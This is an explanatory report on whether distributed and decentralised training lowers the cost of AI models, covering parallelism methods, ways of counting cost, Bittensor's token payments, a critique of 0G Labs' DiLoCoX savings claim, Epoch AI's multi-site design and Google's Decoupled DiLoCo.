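# Does decentralised or distributed training lower the cost of frontier AI models?

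## What is being claimed and how the cost of a model is counted

Distributed training means training one AI model on chips at several separate sites. Large models have more often been built with centralised training, in which all the chips are in one data centre and exchange data over very fast dedicated links. Some companies now spread a training run over several of their own data centres. Other groups use the internet to link machines that belong to many owners, which is usually called decentralised training.

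Supporters of decentralised training often argue that it lowers the cost of AI. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language model that participants trained over the internet, states that such training promises to "reduce training costs" and widen participation. Jake Brukhman, founder of the investment firm CoinFund, went further in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), writing that decentralised training had already proved cheaper per run than training in conventional data centres. He gave no figures, and his firm holds investments in the field. Whether either claim is true depends on which cost it refers to and which model is used for comparison.

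### Training on many chips

A language model consists of layers of calculations that depend on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets those numbers in many small steps. In each step, as OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* (2022) explains, the computer runs a batch of examples forward through the layers to produce outputs. It then works backward through the layers to compute a gradient, a list that shows how much each parameter affected the result and which way to adjust it. An optimisation algorithm uses the batch's average gradient to improve the parameters slightly, and the next step starts from the new values.

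A large training run would take a single chip a century or more, so developers divide the work among many chips. In data parallelism, each participant holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The copies would drift apart if each followed only its own gradient, so the participants average their gradients and all make the same update. This method is synchronous, meaning that every participant must wait for the average before starting the next step. Asynchronous schemes skip this wait, but OpenAI noted that they make learning less efficient and that practitioners generally kept to the synchronous method.

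In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the participant with the next layers. A machine can therefore take part even if its memory can't hold the whole model, and participants only have to send the results from the boundaries between their layers. Participants with later layers sit idle until the earlier layers have finished. Developers reduce this idle time by splitting each batch into small pieces and sending them through the layers one after another.

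How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the point at which communication begins to slow a data-parallel run. The time a chip spends on arithmetic grows with the amount of data it processes in a step. The time it spends exchanging gradients depends on the size of the model and stays the same however little data the chip has processed. The chips therefore stay busy only while

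B / X > C / W

where B is the batch size in tokens (words or fragments of words), X the number of chips, C the arithmetic speed of one chip and W the bandwidth of its link. For Google's TPU v5p, on the links inside its own cluster, C / W comes to about 2,550 tokens per chip. With a home connection of 60 megabits per second in place of W, it comes to tens of millions. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model of 2024, used at most 63 million tokens per step across all its chips together. Enlarging the batch does not help for long either, since beyond a certain size extra examples add little to each update.

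Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over 60-megabit-per-second connections would take roughly 5,000 years, because the run needs about 235,000 exchanges of gradients and each would take about eight days. Business connections are faster, but still much slower than the links inside a cluster. Prime Intellect, a start-up that organises decentralised runs, puts the links between scattered sites at 200 megabits to 100 gigabits per second, compared with up to 800 gigabits per second inside a cluster.

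This need for constant exchange is the main reason large runs have stayed in single data centres. Supporters of decentralised training, such as Lidin and colleagues, argue that synchronising at every step requires costly clusters of thousands of tightly connected chips. They hope to pool cheaper machines instead by synchronising rarely and compressing what the machines send. But Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that links between servers make up only 9–13% of the cost of developing key frontier models, so a large saving would have to come mostly from cheaper chips.

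### Who owns the sites

Distributed training covers any run over separate sites, whoever owns them. Decentralised training is distributed training over the internet on machines with many owners. Some writers use the terms differently. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reserves "distributed" for runs that a central entity coordinates, while Epoch AI, a research group, also applies "decentralized" to a single company's network of data centres. In the paper's examples, xAI trained Grok 3 at one site, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres (distributed), and many contributors trained INTELLECT-1 together over the internet (decentralised).

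Ownership affects cost partly because it determines what network connects the sites. A company can lay fibre between its own sites and reserve it for training. In one test, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of the speed it had reached with the same number of chips in one data centre. An ordinary business internet connection is too slow to replace dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that a 10-gigabit internet link could carry the gradients of a model with only 560 million parameters in under a second.

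The participants in a decentralised run are called peers, and each peer may have one chip or many. For Covenant-72B, each peer needed at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which are data-centre chips. A peer's chips exchanged data constantly among themselves, and only the traffic between peers went over the internet. The run was permissionless, meaning anyone with suitable hardware could join without an organiser's approval, whereas INTELLECT-1 admitted only approved contributors.

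### What counts as the cost of a model

The narrowest cost figure covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI excludes the experimental "derisking runs" that precede it. A well-known example is the $5.576 million in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), calculated from 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

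R&D compute is a broader measure that covers all the computing a developer uses to make models, including experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and final runs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, gives an example of what this adds. To choose a single setting for one stage of the work, the developers trained with four candidate values in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. This took nearly 37,000 chip-hours, which a price for pretraining alone would leave out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examined three companies and found that final runs made up less than half of this spending at each.

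Total development cost also includes staff and data. Cottier and colleagues estimated most of this total for four models, including GPT-4, by adding the pay and equity of research staff to the cost of hardware and energy for experiments and final training runs. Distributed training affects the computing cost and leaves staff costs unchanged, or raises them if the engineering is harder.

Each of these totals also depends on how the chips are priced. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost only $40 million, including energy, if it was charged just for the value the chips lost during the run. Pricing runs at public cloud rates gave figures about twice as high, on average, as this second method. The pricing method can therefore determine whether decentralised training appears to save money. A decentralised network that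 charges half the public cloud rate looks cheap to a developer who rents at that rate, but by these estimates it would only match the costs of a developer who owns its chips.

### Cheaper than what

The cost of building a model of a given ability falls steadily, with or without distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. In January 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy reported beating its score for about $73, in three hours on one machine with eight chips (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost therefore fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. By contrast, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training runs for frontier models, the most capable of their day, rose by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016.

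Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how both trends can hold at once. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money invested, f_h converts money into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. An improvement in either function has an access effect, because a given performance now costs less, and a performance effect, because a given sum now buys more. Developers with the largest budgets benefit from the performance effect, so they can stay ahead while yesterday's abilities become cheap. A method that halved the cost of training would therefore make the leading model cheaper only if its developer chose to bank the saving instead of training something larger. Decentralised training also pulls the two functions in opposite directions, since pooled chips may provide more computation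 per dollar while infrequent synchronisation gets less performance out of each computation.

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B "competitive" with centralised models of similar size, comparing it mainly with K2, from the LLM360 project, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which dates from 2023. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. It was trained on a little over half as much text as LLaMA-2-70B, though Lidin and colleagues caution that the models also differed in data and training recipe. The results are good evidence that a run over the internet can produce a sound model of that class, but they are little evidence about the frontier. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, wrote that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but "might be a bit old fashioned in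 2026". The results also can't isolate a saving from distribution, because three years of general progress separate the two models. For a question about cost, "competitive" is more useful if it means matching the quality of a centralised run that uses methods of the same date, for the same money or less.

### From operations to dollars

Training computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For most language models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts six FLOP per parameter per token of training text, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens needs 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion FLOP, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

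Denain and Wu convert such a figure into money with this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

MFU stands for model FLOP utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large runs. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

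A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and an MFU of one third does 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of useful work in an hour, so training the model above takes a million chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish in about six weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $2 million.

The cost estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions about MFU and price. Denain and Wu allow an MFU of 15–35% for this kind of training and a price of $1.50–$3.00. Over those ranges, the same run could cost from $1.4 million to $6.7 million, a wider spread than most of the savings in dispute.

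Reports on distributed runs often quote other efficiency measures that sound like MFU. Compute utilisation is the share of a run's time that the chips spend computing instead of waiting for communication. Goodput is the share of a cluster's allotted time that goes into useful training steps after failures and restarts. A run can have compute utilisation above 90% and still have a low MFU if its chips operate well below their peak speed while computing.

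### Comparing a distributed run with a centralised one

Dividing the cost of a distributed run by the cost of a centralised run of equal quality cancels most of the uncertain terms. What remains is a short formula:

Relative cost = price ratio × extra-compute factor × redundancy ÷ relative speed

A result below 1 means that the distributed run is cheaper. The values in the table are hypothetical.

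| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Price ratio | Price of a distributed chip-hour, divided by the price of an hour on an equivalent chip in a data centre | 0.5 |
| Extra-compute factor | How many times more computation the distributed run needs to reach the same quality | 1.3 |
| Redundancy | Chip-hours that someone must pay for, per chip-hour that contributes to the model | 1.2 |
| Relative speed | Useful arithmetic per contributing chip-hour, as a fraction of the centralised rate | 0.8 |

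Redundancy is the least familiar of these costs. For example, the organisers of Covenant-72B kept slightly more peers working in each round than they needed, so that a spare could replace any peer that dropped out. The spares' computing costs money whether or not the results are used to train the model.

With these values, the relative cost is 0.5 × 1.3 × 1.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.975. For the $2 million run, the extra computation raises the chip-hours needed from 1 million to 1.3 million, redundancy raises them to 1.56 million, and the lower speed raises them to 1.95 million. At $1 each instead of $2, they cost $1.95 million, a saving of 2.5%.

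The terms multiply, so moderate losses compound quickly. With the other three values fixed, the pooled chips must cost less than about 51% of the data-centre price for the developer to save anything. But if the network wasted no chip-hours and ran at 95% of the centralised speed, half-price chips would cut the cost by nearly a third, even with 1.3 times the computation.

A company that spreads a training run over its own data centres pays about the same for its chips at every site. NVIDIA measured multi-site training at 96% of single-site speed. At that speed, and with no other losses, the run would cost about 4% more than at a single site (a relative cost of 1.04), unless the additional sites had cheaper power or buildings.

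## The case that pooled hardware makes training cheaper

In the worked example above, a decentralised run saved money only if its chips cost less than about half the data-centre price. Supporters of pooled hardware think they can get chips that cheaply, because many chips sit idle or are in places that large developers overlook.

Most of the argument comes from companies that build networks for pooled training and would profit if those networks succeeded. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people for AI work. Macrocosmos runs IOTA, another Bittensor project, which uses pipeline parallelism, splitting a model's layers across machines. Pluralis Research and Gensyn develop systems for training over the internet, and 0G Labs operates a blockchain for AI services.

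### Cheaper machines and power

Covenant AI first argues that tightly connected clusters are expensive. Gensyn's *GPT@home* adds that they are fragile, because one failed chip can halt thousands of others in a synchronous run. Meta had more than 400 unexpected interruptions, about eight a day, while training one of its Llama models, and used only 38–43% of its chips' capacity. If every participant holds a full copy of the model, the others can keep training when one drops out. However, Gensyn concedes that hardware and network failures would be more common among home machines.

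Idle hardware offers a larger potential saving. A company that builds a data centre has to earn back the price of its chips. Someone who bought a graphics card to play games has already paid for it, so renting it out overnight costs only electricity and some wear, and any payment above that is a gain. Gensyn argues that consumer devices often deliver more performance per dollar than data-centre cards, and that linking them would push prices down by adding competition for training work.

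Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis Research, argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) that a pool can tolerate chips that spend much of their time waiting for data. That waiting wastes expensive equipment in a data centre, but the owner of a pooled machine may also be using it for everyday tasks, so the lost time costs little as long as the whole network trains quickly enough.

Long also expects cheaper power. Scattered machines could sit beside small energy sources, such as generators that burn landfill gas, or use surplus electricity from renewables. They would need less new infrastructure and therefore fewer permits. He adds that they would avoid the cost of cooling, which he puts at about 40% of a data centre's operating expenses.

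Saving energy can't cut the total cost much, since Cottier and colleagues put energy at only 2–6% of the cost of developing key frontier models. It is also doubtful that small machines use energy more efficiently. Long compares Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip that draws about 100 watts, with NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip that draws 700. On his figures, the H100 reads its memory about eight times as fast, so it moves slightly more data per watt. He accepts that groups of small devices may also do less computation per watt.

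Slow connections offset part of any saving on chips. Gensyn cites an experiment that trained a model across three continents over links 100 times slower than those in a data centre. Training was 1.7 to 3.5 times slower. A developer who rents chips for that much longer breaks even only if their hourly price is 29% to 59% of the data-centre price, before counting any other losses.

The supply of nearly free machines is limited too. In 2020 about two million devices joined Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers for medical research. Together they reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. By Gensyn's figures, the cluster that trained GPT-4 peaked at about 2.6 times that speed, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s would peak at about 40 times that speed. Gensyn blames the shortfall on volunteers having to bear all the costs.

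Long points to Bitcoin as evidence that payment can remove this limit. Bitcoin miners, who earn new coins by running computers, used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times the power he estimated for the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. But miners typically buy specialised machines, and their earnings have to cover the full cost. A training network that outgrew the supply of idle hardware would similarly have to attract owners who could rent their chips to someone else, and pay them close to the market rate. Idle hardware is therefore more likely to make small runs cheap than frontier runs.

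### Sharing the bill and owning the model

Pooling can also spread the cost of a run without reducing it. If 100 contributors each supply 1% of the computing for a $10 million run, each spends at most $100,000. This could help universities and small companies that can't raise the whole sum. Gensyn argues that researchers could also publish their work more freely if they no longer had to earn back enormous computing budgets. 0G Labs' *Beyond Centralized Limits* describes a future with "community-funded training campaigns" and models that anyone can help shape, own and benefit from.

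Long believes that decentralised training can compete on cost, but writes that "we do not care about the price of training (within reason)" if the more expensive method produces a better model. He argues that users can easily switch to the best model, so its developer can spread the cost of training over much more use. In his view, a network that gathered more computing power than any company could therefore produce the leading model and succeed, even if each operation cost it more.

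Long's larger proposal is for a protocol to train and hold foundation models. A protocol is a set of rules that the participants' software enforces, as Bitcoin's software enforces the rules for creating coins. Contributors would create the models within the protocol, the public would own them, and no single company would govern them.

Pipeline parallelism could give contributors a reason to pay for training up front, in the same way that shareholders fund a factory. Because no participant has a complete copy of the model, anyone who wants to use it has to send requests through the network. The protocol can charge for those requests and share the income among contributors according to the computing they supplied.

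The arrangement has drawbacks. Long notes that several machines must hold the same parameters, or part of the model would be lost when a participant left. Participants could also collude to assemble a full copy. Using the model would be slow, because each new token must pass through every group of layers in turn. With ten groups and a delay of 50 milliseconds at each, a token would take half a second and a 500-token answer more than four minutes. Long ranks the speed and cost of using a model above the cost of training it.

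Anyone can download Covenant-72B's weights for free, so contributors can't charge for exclusive access to the model and have to be paid some other way.

### How Bittensor pays for training

On Bittensor, that payment comes from newly issued cryptocurrency. In *State of Bittensor*, Martin Gaspar, a strategist at the crypto firm FalconX, describes how the system worked in spring 2026. He also owns a Bittensor data business that benefits if interest in the network grows.

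Bittensor's software regularly issues new tokens of its main currency, TAO. The daily amount halves when the total supply reaches set thresholds, the first of which was 10.5 million tokens.

The software divides the new TAO among up to 128 subnets. Each subnet organises one kind of work, such as training a language model, and has its own token. People stake TAO in a subnet by exchanging it for the subnet's token. A subnet's share of new TAO depends on how much people have staked in it minus how much they have withdrawn, averaged over roughly 87 days. The new TAO goes into the subnet's pool, a reserve of both tokens where anyone can swap one for the other.

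Within each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it. For Covenant-72B, validators applied a miner's update to the model and measured how much the update reduced the model's errors on a small sample of text. Miners receive newly issued subnet tokens according to their scores. Validators and the subnet's operator also receive a share.

Miners need ordinary money for chips and electricity. They can get it by swapping their subnet tokens for TAO and selling the TAO on an exchange. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 TAO and 100,000 subnet tokens, which makes each token worth 0.1 TAO. In many such pools, a trade must leave the product of the two reserves unchanged. Under that rule, a miner who sells 1,000 tokens receives about 99 TAO, and the token's price falls by about 2%. The TAO in the pool came from stakers and new issuance, and the dollars come from whoever buys the miner's TAO.

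Critics object that paying miners in tokens moves the cost of training to token holders without reducing it. Suppose a chip-hour costs a miner $2 in hardware and power, and the network pays for it with new tokens worth $3. The developer may spend almost nothing on computing, but token holders bear the $3 cost because the new tokens dilute the value of the ones they own. If a data centre charges $2.50 for the same work, the decentralised run is more expensive overall.

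Bittensor's fee income is small compared with what it pays out. Gaspar puts its revenue at about $17 million a year, from transaction and subnet registration fees. Several subnets also earn more than $1 million a year each. He reports that subnets were receiving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of tokens a year around the time of a reform in early 2025. TAO issuance has since halved, but half of $200 million, the low end of that range, would still be about six times the network's revenue.

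Gaspar reports several replies to the charge that Bittensor overpays. One is that investors also subsidise conventional AI companies for years before they make a profit. Supporters also argue that generous rewards attract the best miners to a young network, and they expect revenue or a higher TAO price to sustain it later. The subsidy could therefore be a reasonable investment, but a subsidised price is not evidence of a low cost.

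A stronger reply is that the hardware would otherwise earn little. If a miner's card would have sat idle, the only cost to society is electricity and wear, even when the token reward is much larger than that. The extra reward is a transfer from token holders to the miner. This argument suits a network of gaming computers but does not fit Covenant-72B well, because its peers needed data-centre chips, which their owners can usually rent to other AI developers. Using those chips for Covenant-72B therefore costs about as much as the rent they would have earned.

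Bittensor's way of dividing new TAO also makes it harder for a training subnet to pay for computing. Its miners have large bills, so they tend to sell their tokens, which reduces the subnet's share of new TAO. Subnets can protect their share by destroying the tokens meant for miners. In mid-April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of their miners' rewards. Gaspar sees this as a reason to ask how these miners are being paid and whether the network was overpaying.

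Miners also bear considerable price risk. In spring 2026 only four subnets could absorb $1 million of trading without their token's price moving by more than 2%. The token of Chutes, the largest subnet, was 78% below its April 2025 peak. Miners who pay for electricity in dollars will usually want extra compensation for this risk, which raises the cost of a token-funded run.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

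Covenant AI operated three of Bittensor's 15 most valuable subnets, including Templar, where it trained Covenant-72B. On 9 April 2026 the company announced that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's governance contradicted the network's commitment to decentralisation and that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves still had authority over it.

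Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token issuance to Covenant's subnets. Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%* notes that this would have cut off the team's income. Dare also accused Steeves of arranging large sales of TAO to put financial pressure on the company. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied being able to suspend issuance.

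Covenant AI sold all its subnet tokens, and the price of its subnets fell by as much as 40% almost immediately. TAO fell by 15% according to The Block, and by 24% within hours according to Gaspar.

None of this had to do with the price of chips or power, so it is weak evidence about the cost of pooled computing. It is better evidence about the risks of paying for computing with tokens, because a large training run needs steady funding for months. If Dare is right, one person could cut that funding off. Even if Steeves is right, the funding depended on how many people chose to stake TAO in the subnet, which can change quickly.

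Token holders also had little claim on what they had helped fund. Templar became the third most valuable subnet after news of the 72-billion-parameter run spread, but its team could sell its tokens and take its expertise elsewhere. Steeves alleges that Dare wanted to use that success to raise outside money. Gaspar notes that Nous Research, another AI developer that gave up its Bittensor subnet, raised money at a valuation of $1 billion. Investors who expect successful teams to leave will pay less for subnet tokens, so the same number of tokens will buy less computing.

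Steeves responded by proposing Locked Stake, which would require operators to lock up their tokens to keep control of a subnet. Gaspar warns that operators might still sell their locked tokens through private deals. Training on Bittensor continued through IOTA, and others began training a model with 1 billion parameters on the old Templar subnet, compared with 72 billion for Covenant AI's model.

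### DiLoCoX-107B and the 95% claim

0G Labs advertises the largest saving of any of these companies. In a March 2026 press release, it said that its approach cuts costs by up to 95% compared with centralised alternatives, and credited the figure to Forbes (0G Labs, 2026). The company was promoting DiLoCoX-107B, a 107-billion-parameter model it had developed with the Chinese telecoms operator China Mobile. It also said that the model had achieved 357 times the communication efficiency of standard methods.

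The 357-fold figure comes from *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment on 160 NVIDIA A800 chips in 20 machines. The researchers imitated a decentralised network by using software to limit the bandwidth for data parallelism to 1 gigabit per second. When the machines synchronised after every step, as is usual, they processed 10.4 tokens per second. With DiLoCoX they processed 3,728, roughly 357 times as many. DiLoCoX is faster because groups of machines train alone for many steps, then compress their updates and send them while the next round of training runs.

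The experiment therefore measured how much DiLoCoX helps on a slow network. It did not compare decentralised training with a normal data centre. Qi and colleagues obscure this in their conclusion by describing the speedup as relative to "a centralized cluster".

At six FLOP per parameter per token, the reported 3,728 tokens per second on a 107-billion-parameter model comes to roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 1.5 × 10¹³ per chip. An A800's peak is about 3.1 × 10¹⁴, so the MFU was about 5%, far below the 30–50% typical of large data-centre runs. Qi and colleagues did not test the same chips on fast links, so some of the gap may come from causes other than slow links, such as the chips' small memory. But the result gives no reason to think DiLoCoX gets more work out of a chip than a data centre does.

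The faster method also produced a worse model. After 4,000 steps its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary synchronisation. Loss is on a logarithmic scale, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 67 equally likely tokens instead of 49, although Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible. Compression caused more than half of the gap. Without it the loss fell to 4.02, but the speed dropped to 1,168 tokens per second.

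The run was also very short. Its training text, WikiText-103, is a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. At 3,728 tokens per second, DiLoCoX could process that text once in about seven and a half hours, but it would need more than nine years to process the roughly 1.1 trillion tokens used to train Covenant-72B. 0G Labs' blog post *DiLoCoX* acknowledges that the experiment was "a proof-of-concept run, not production-scale training" and that the slow network was simulated.

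The experiment was still a technical advance. An earlier open-source method, OpenDiLoCo, ran out of memory on a model of this size. DiLoCoX avoided this by dividing the model's layers among machines. The newsletter Import AI (2025) took the result as a sign that distributed training might approach industrial scale.

None of this supports a 95% saving. Qi and colleagues give no cost for the run, and 0G Labs (2025) made no claim about cost when it announced the research. The company attributes the saving to removing expensive centralised overhead, not to cheaper hardware, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *0G Retrains 107B Model in Public*. But the links between servers are only a small part of the cost of a frontier model, so removing them entirely would leave most of the cost.

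A 95% saving would be hard to achieve even with very cheap hardware. If a chip-hour costs $2 in a data centre, the same work would have to cost 10 cents on pooled hardware. An H100 that draws 700 watts uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which leaves 3 cents for everything else. If the pooled chip ran at a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 5% instead of 30%, it would do a sixth as much useful work per hour, and the developer would have to pay less than 2 cents an hour for it, which would not cover the electricity.

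A full training run with published accounts could have tested the claim. 0G Labs announced in March 2026 that it would retrain the 107-billion-parameter model in public. The company promised to document the run's data and progress, verify the work with secure hardware and release the finished weights.

There is no sign that the company had finished the retraining by early December 2026. An August version of 0G Labs' *DiLoCoX* still described it as under way. Meanwhile the company released a smaller model, which it called the first it had trained, deployed and served on its own systems. *0G's first proprietary AI model is live* (0G Labs, 2026) explains that this 35-billion-parameter model is an adapted version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. Building on Qwen saved 0G Labs most of the cost of pretraining, which Alibaba had already paid. The company's next model, 0GM-2.0, also has 35 billion parameters.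 *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026), a report on its launch on 3 December, does not mention the larger model.

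## The case for spreading a run over a company's own data centres

A company that owns its data centres pays about the same for chips at every site, so it has little to gain from the discounts that supporters of pooled hardware hope for. It may still want to spread a training run across sites because a single site may not be able to supply enough electricity for the largest runs. More electricity lets the company train a larger model sooner, but doesn't make each operation cheaper. Spreading a large run could also reduce the time lost when one broken chip stops all the others. That would lower the cost, since the company pays for its chips whether or not they do useful work.

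### A ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI designed a hypothetical run for a company that can't find enough power in one place. Epoch projects that training clusters could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can produce. John Ketchum, who runs the utility NextEra, has said some sites could readily support one gigawatt but five would "take some work".

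Many gas-fired plants in the US run only when demand peaks. On Epoch AI's list, a plant in Maryland has the most spare capacity, roughly 800 megawatts, and generates about 2% of what it could in a year. The design puts data centres beside 23 such plants in the eastern US and joins them in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre. The data centres would hold about 3.7 million GPUs in total. At a model FLOP utilisation of 30%, those chips could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as much as the largest run at the time had used. Epoch AI imagines using them to train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens.

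The sites would use ordinary data parallelism and exchange gradients before each update. The model would therefore learn just as it would on one campus, with no extra computation. The only question is whether the exchange is fast enough, and that depends on how long each update lasts:

Time per update = length of run × batch size ÷ training tokens

Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments that batches of up to 1.1 billion tokens would be useful for a run this large. At that batch size, the run would need about 1.8 million updates, with 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI limits the exchange to about 250 milliseconds, or 5% of that time. Even if every chip sat idle during the exchange, the run would take only five days longer.

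A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre. Sending the gradients takes longer, because at 16 bits per parameter they come to about 1.15 million gigabits, and each site has to send roughly that much to its neighbour. A link that carries 6 million gigabits per second could do this in about 190 milliseconds, which keeps the total under the limit. Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that it would be cheap compared with everything else the company has to buy.

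| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fibre | $290 million |
| Switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Buildings | $90 billion |
| Servers | $150 billion |

The network's $410 million is about 0.17% of the $240 billion for buildings and servers. The true figure is probably higher, because Epoch AI's cost list omits the optical transceivers that send and receive the signals. The ring would need about 345,000 transceivers, each carrying 800 gigabits per second. If they cost $10,000 apiece, they would add about $3.5 billion, still only 1.4% of the cost of the buildings and servers.

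A delay in getting power could easily cost more than the network. If the servers lose their value evenly over five years, they lose about $82 million a day with or without electricity, so five idle days cost as much as Epoch AI's whole network. If using 23 smaller sites let the company switch on its servers a month earlier, it would avoid about $2.5 billion in lost value. The company could also avoid that loss by buying the servers later, but then it would have to release its model later too.

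The design works only if very large batches remain useful. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest used to train DeepSeek-V3, each update would last 0.27 seconds, and the exchange would lengthen the run by nearly 80%. With the 4-million-token batches used for GPT-3, an update would last 17 milliseconds, less than a signal takes to travel the length of the fibre.

Small batches would also limit training on a single campus. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that three-month runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be inefficient on the hardware of the time, because moving data would take longer than the arithmetic. The ten-gigawatt run is more than twice that size. But when Epoch AI assumed that useful batch sizes grow faster with the amount of training data, as another research group had just reported, the limit rose to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

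### One campus or many

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus if they can get the power. Long-distance links add points of failure, and engineers have to coordinate saved copies of the model and schedule work across sites. The company also needs permits from many authorities and skilled workers in many places. A single campus is safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across sites, as well as communication-heavy methods that may not. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, said its 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts.

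The main argument for using many sites is that it is hard to get enough power from the electricity grid at one. In the US, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than it expected. Even the highest-capacity transmission lines in the US carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. By contrast, one study that Epoch AI cites found room on the existing grid for 76 gigawatts of new data centres, if they cut their power use for about 22 hours a year.

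Epoch AI therefore predicts that companies will build the largest sites they can and link them only when they must, probably for runs above 10 gigawatts. On this view, distribution makes larger runs possible at a small extra cost. With the full five-day delay and Epoch AI's network costs, the 10-gigawatt run would cost about 5% more than the same run on one campus, if such a campus existed.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

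Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 2.4 million has one every 13 seconds. In the simplest kind of synchronous training, each failure stops the whole cluster until someone repairs or replaces the chip. An elastic system drops the group of chips that contains the broken one and continues with the rest, but every chip still has to stop for tens of seconds while this happens.

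A team at Google developed a method that avoids these pauses, which Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Two earlier Google methods, DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, reduced how much data the participants exchanged but still made them wait for one another. Decoupled DiLoCo removes the waiting:

1. Engineers split the cluster into several independent groups of chips, called learners. Each learner has a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data, and it trains without waiting for the others.
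2. The software divides the model's parameters into 24 fragments of similar size. It synchronises one fragment at each training step, so it covers the whole model every 24 steps.
3. After each step, every learner tells a central synchroniser how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. The synchroniser runs on ordinary processors, which are more reliable than AI chips.
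4. The synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was a single learner.
5. It then waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that slower learners can be included.
6. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported, combines their changes and sends the result to every learner. Each learner replaces its own copy of the fragment when the new one arrives.

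The grace window uses time that would otherwise go to waste. Synchronising a fragment can take up to two training steps without holding up any learner, so the time left over is

Slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach quorum + time to synchronise)

If a step takes 5 seconds, the quorum 1 second and the synchronisation 4 seconds, the slack is 5 seconds. The synchroniser can wait for more learners during part of that time.

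Learners can get through very different amounts of work between updates, so the synchroniser gives each one a weight:

Weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Suppose one learner has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps. Its weight is 24 (millions of tokens) × 1 (million tokens per step), or 24. A second learner has run at half speed and processed 12 million tokens in 12 steps, so its weight is 12 × 1, or 12. A third has lost half its chips and processed 12 million tokens in 24 steps, so its weight is 12 × 0.5, or 6. Its updates count for less than the second learner's because it based each step on fewer examples.

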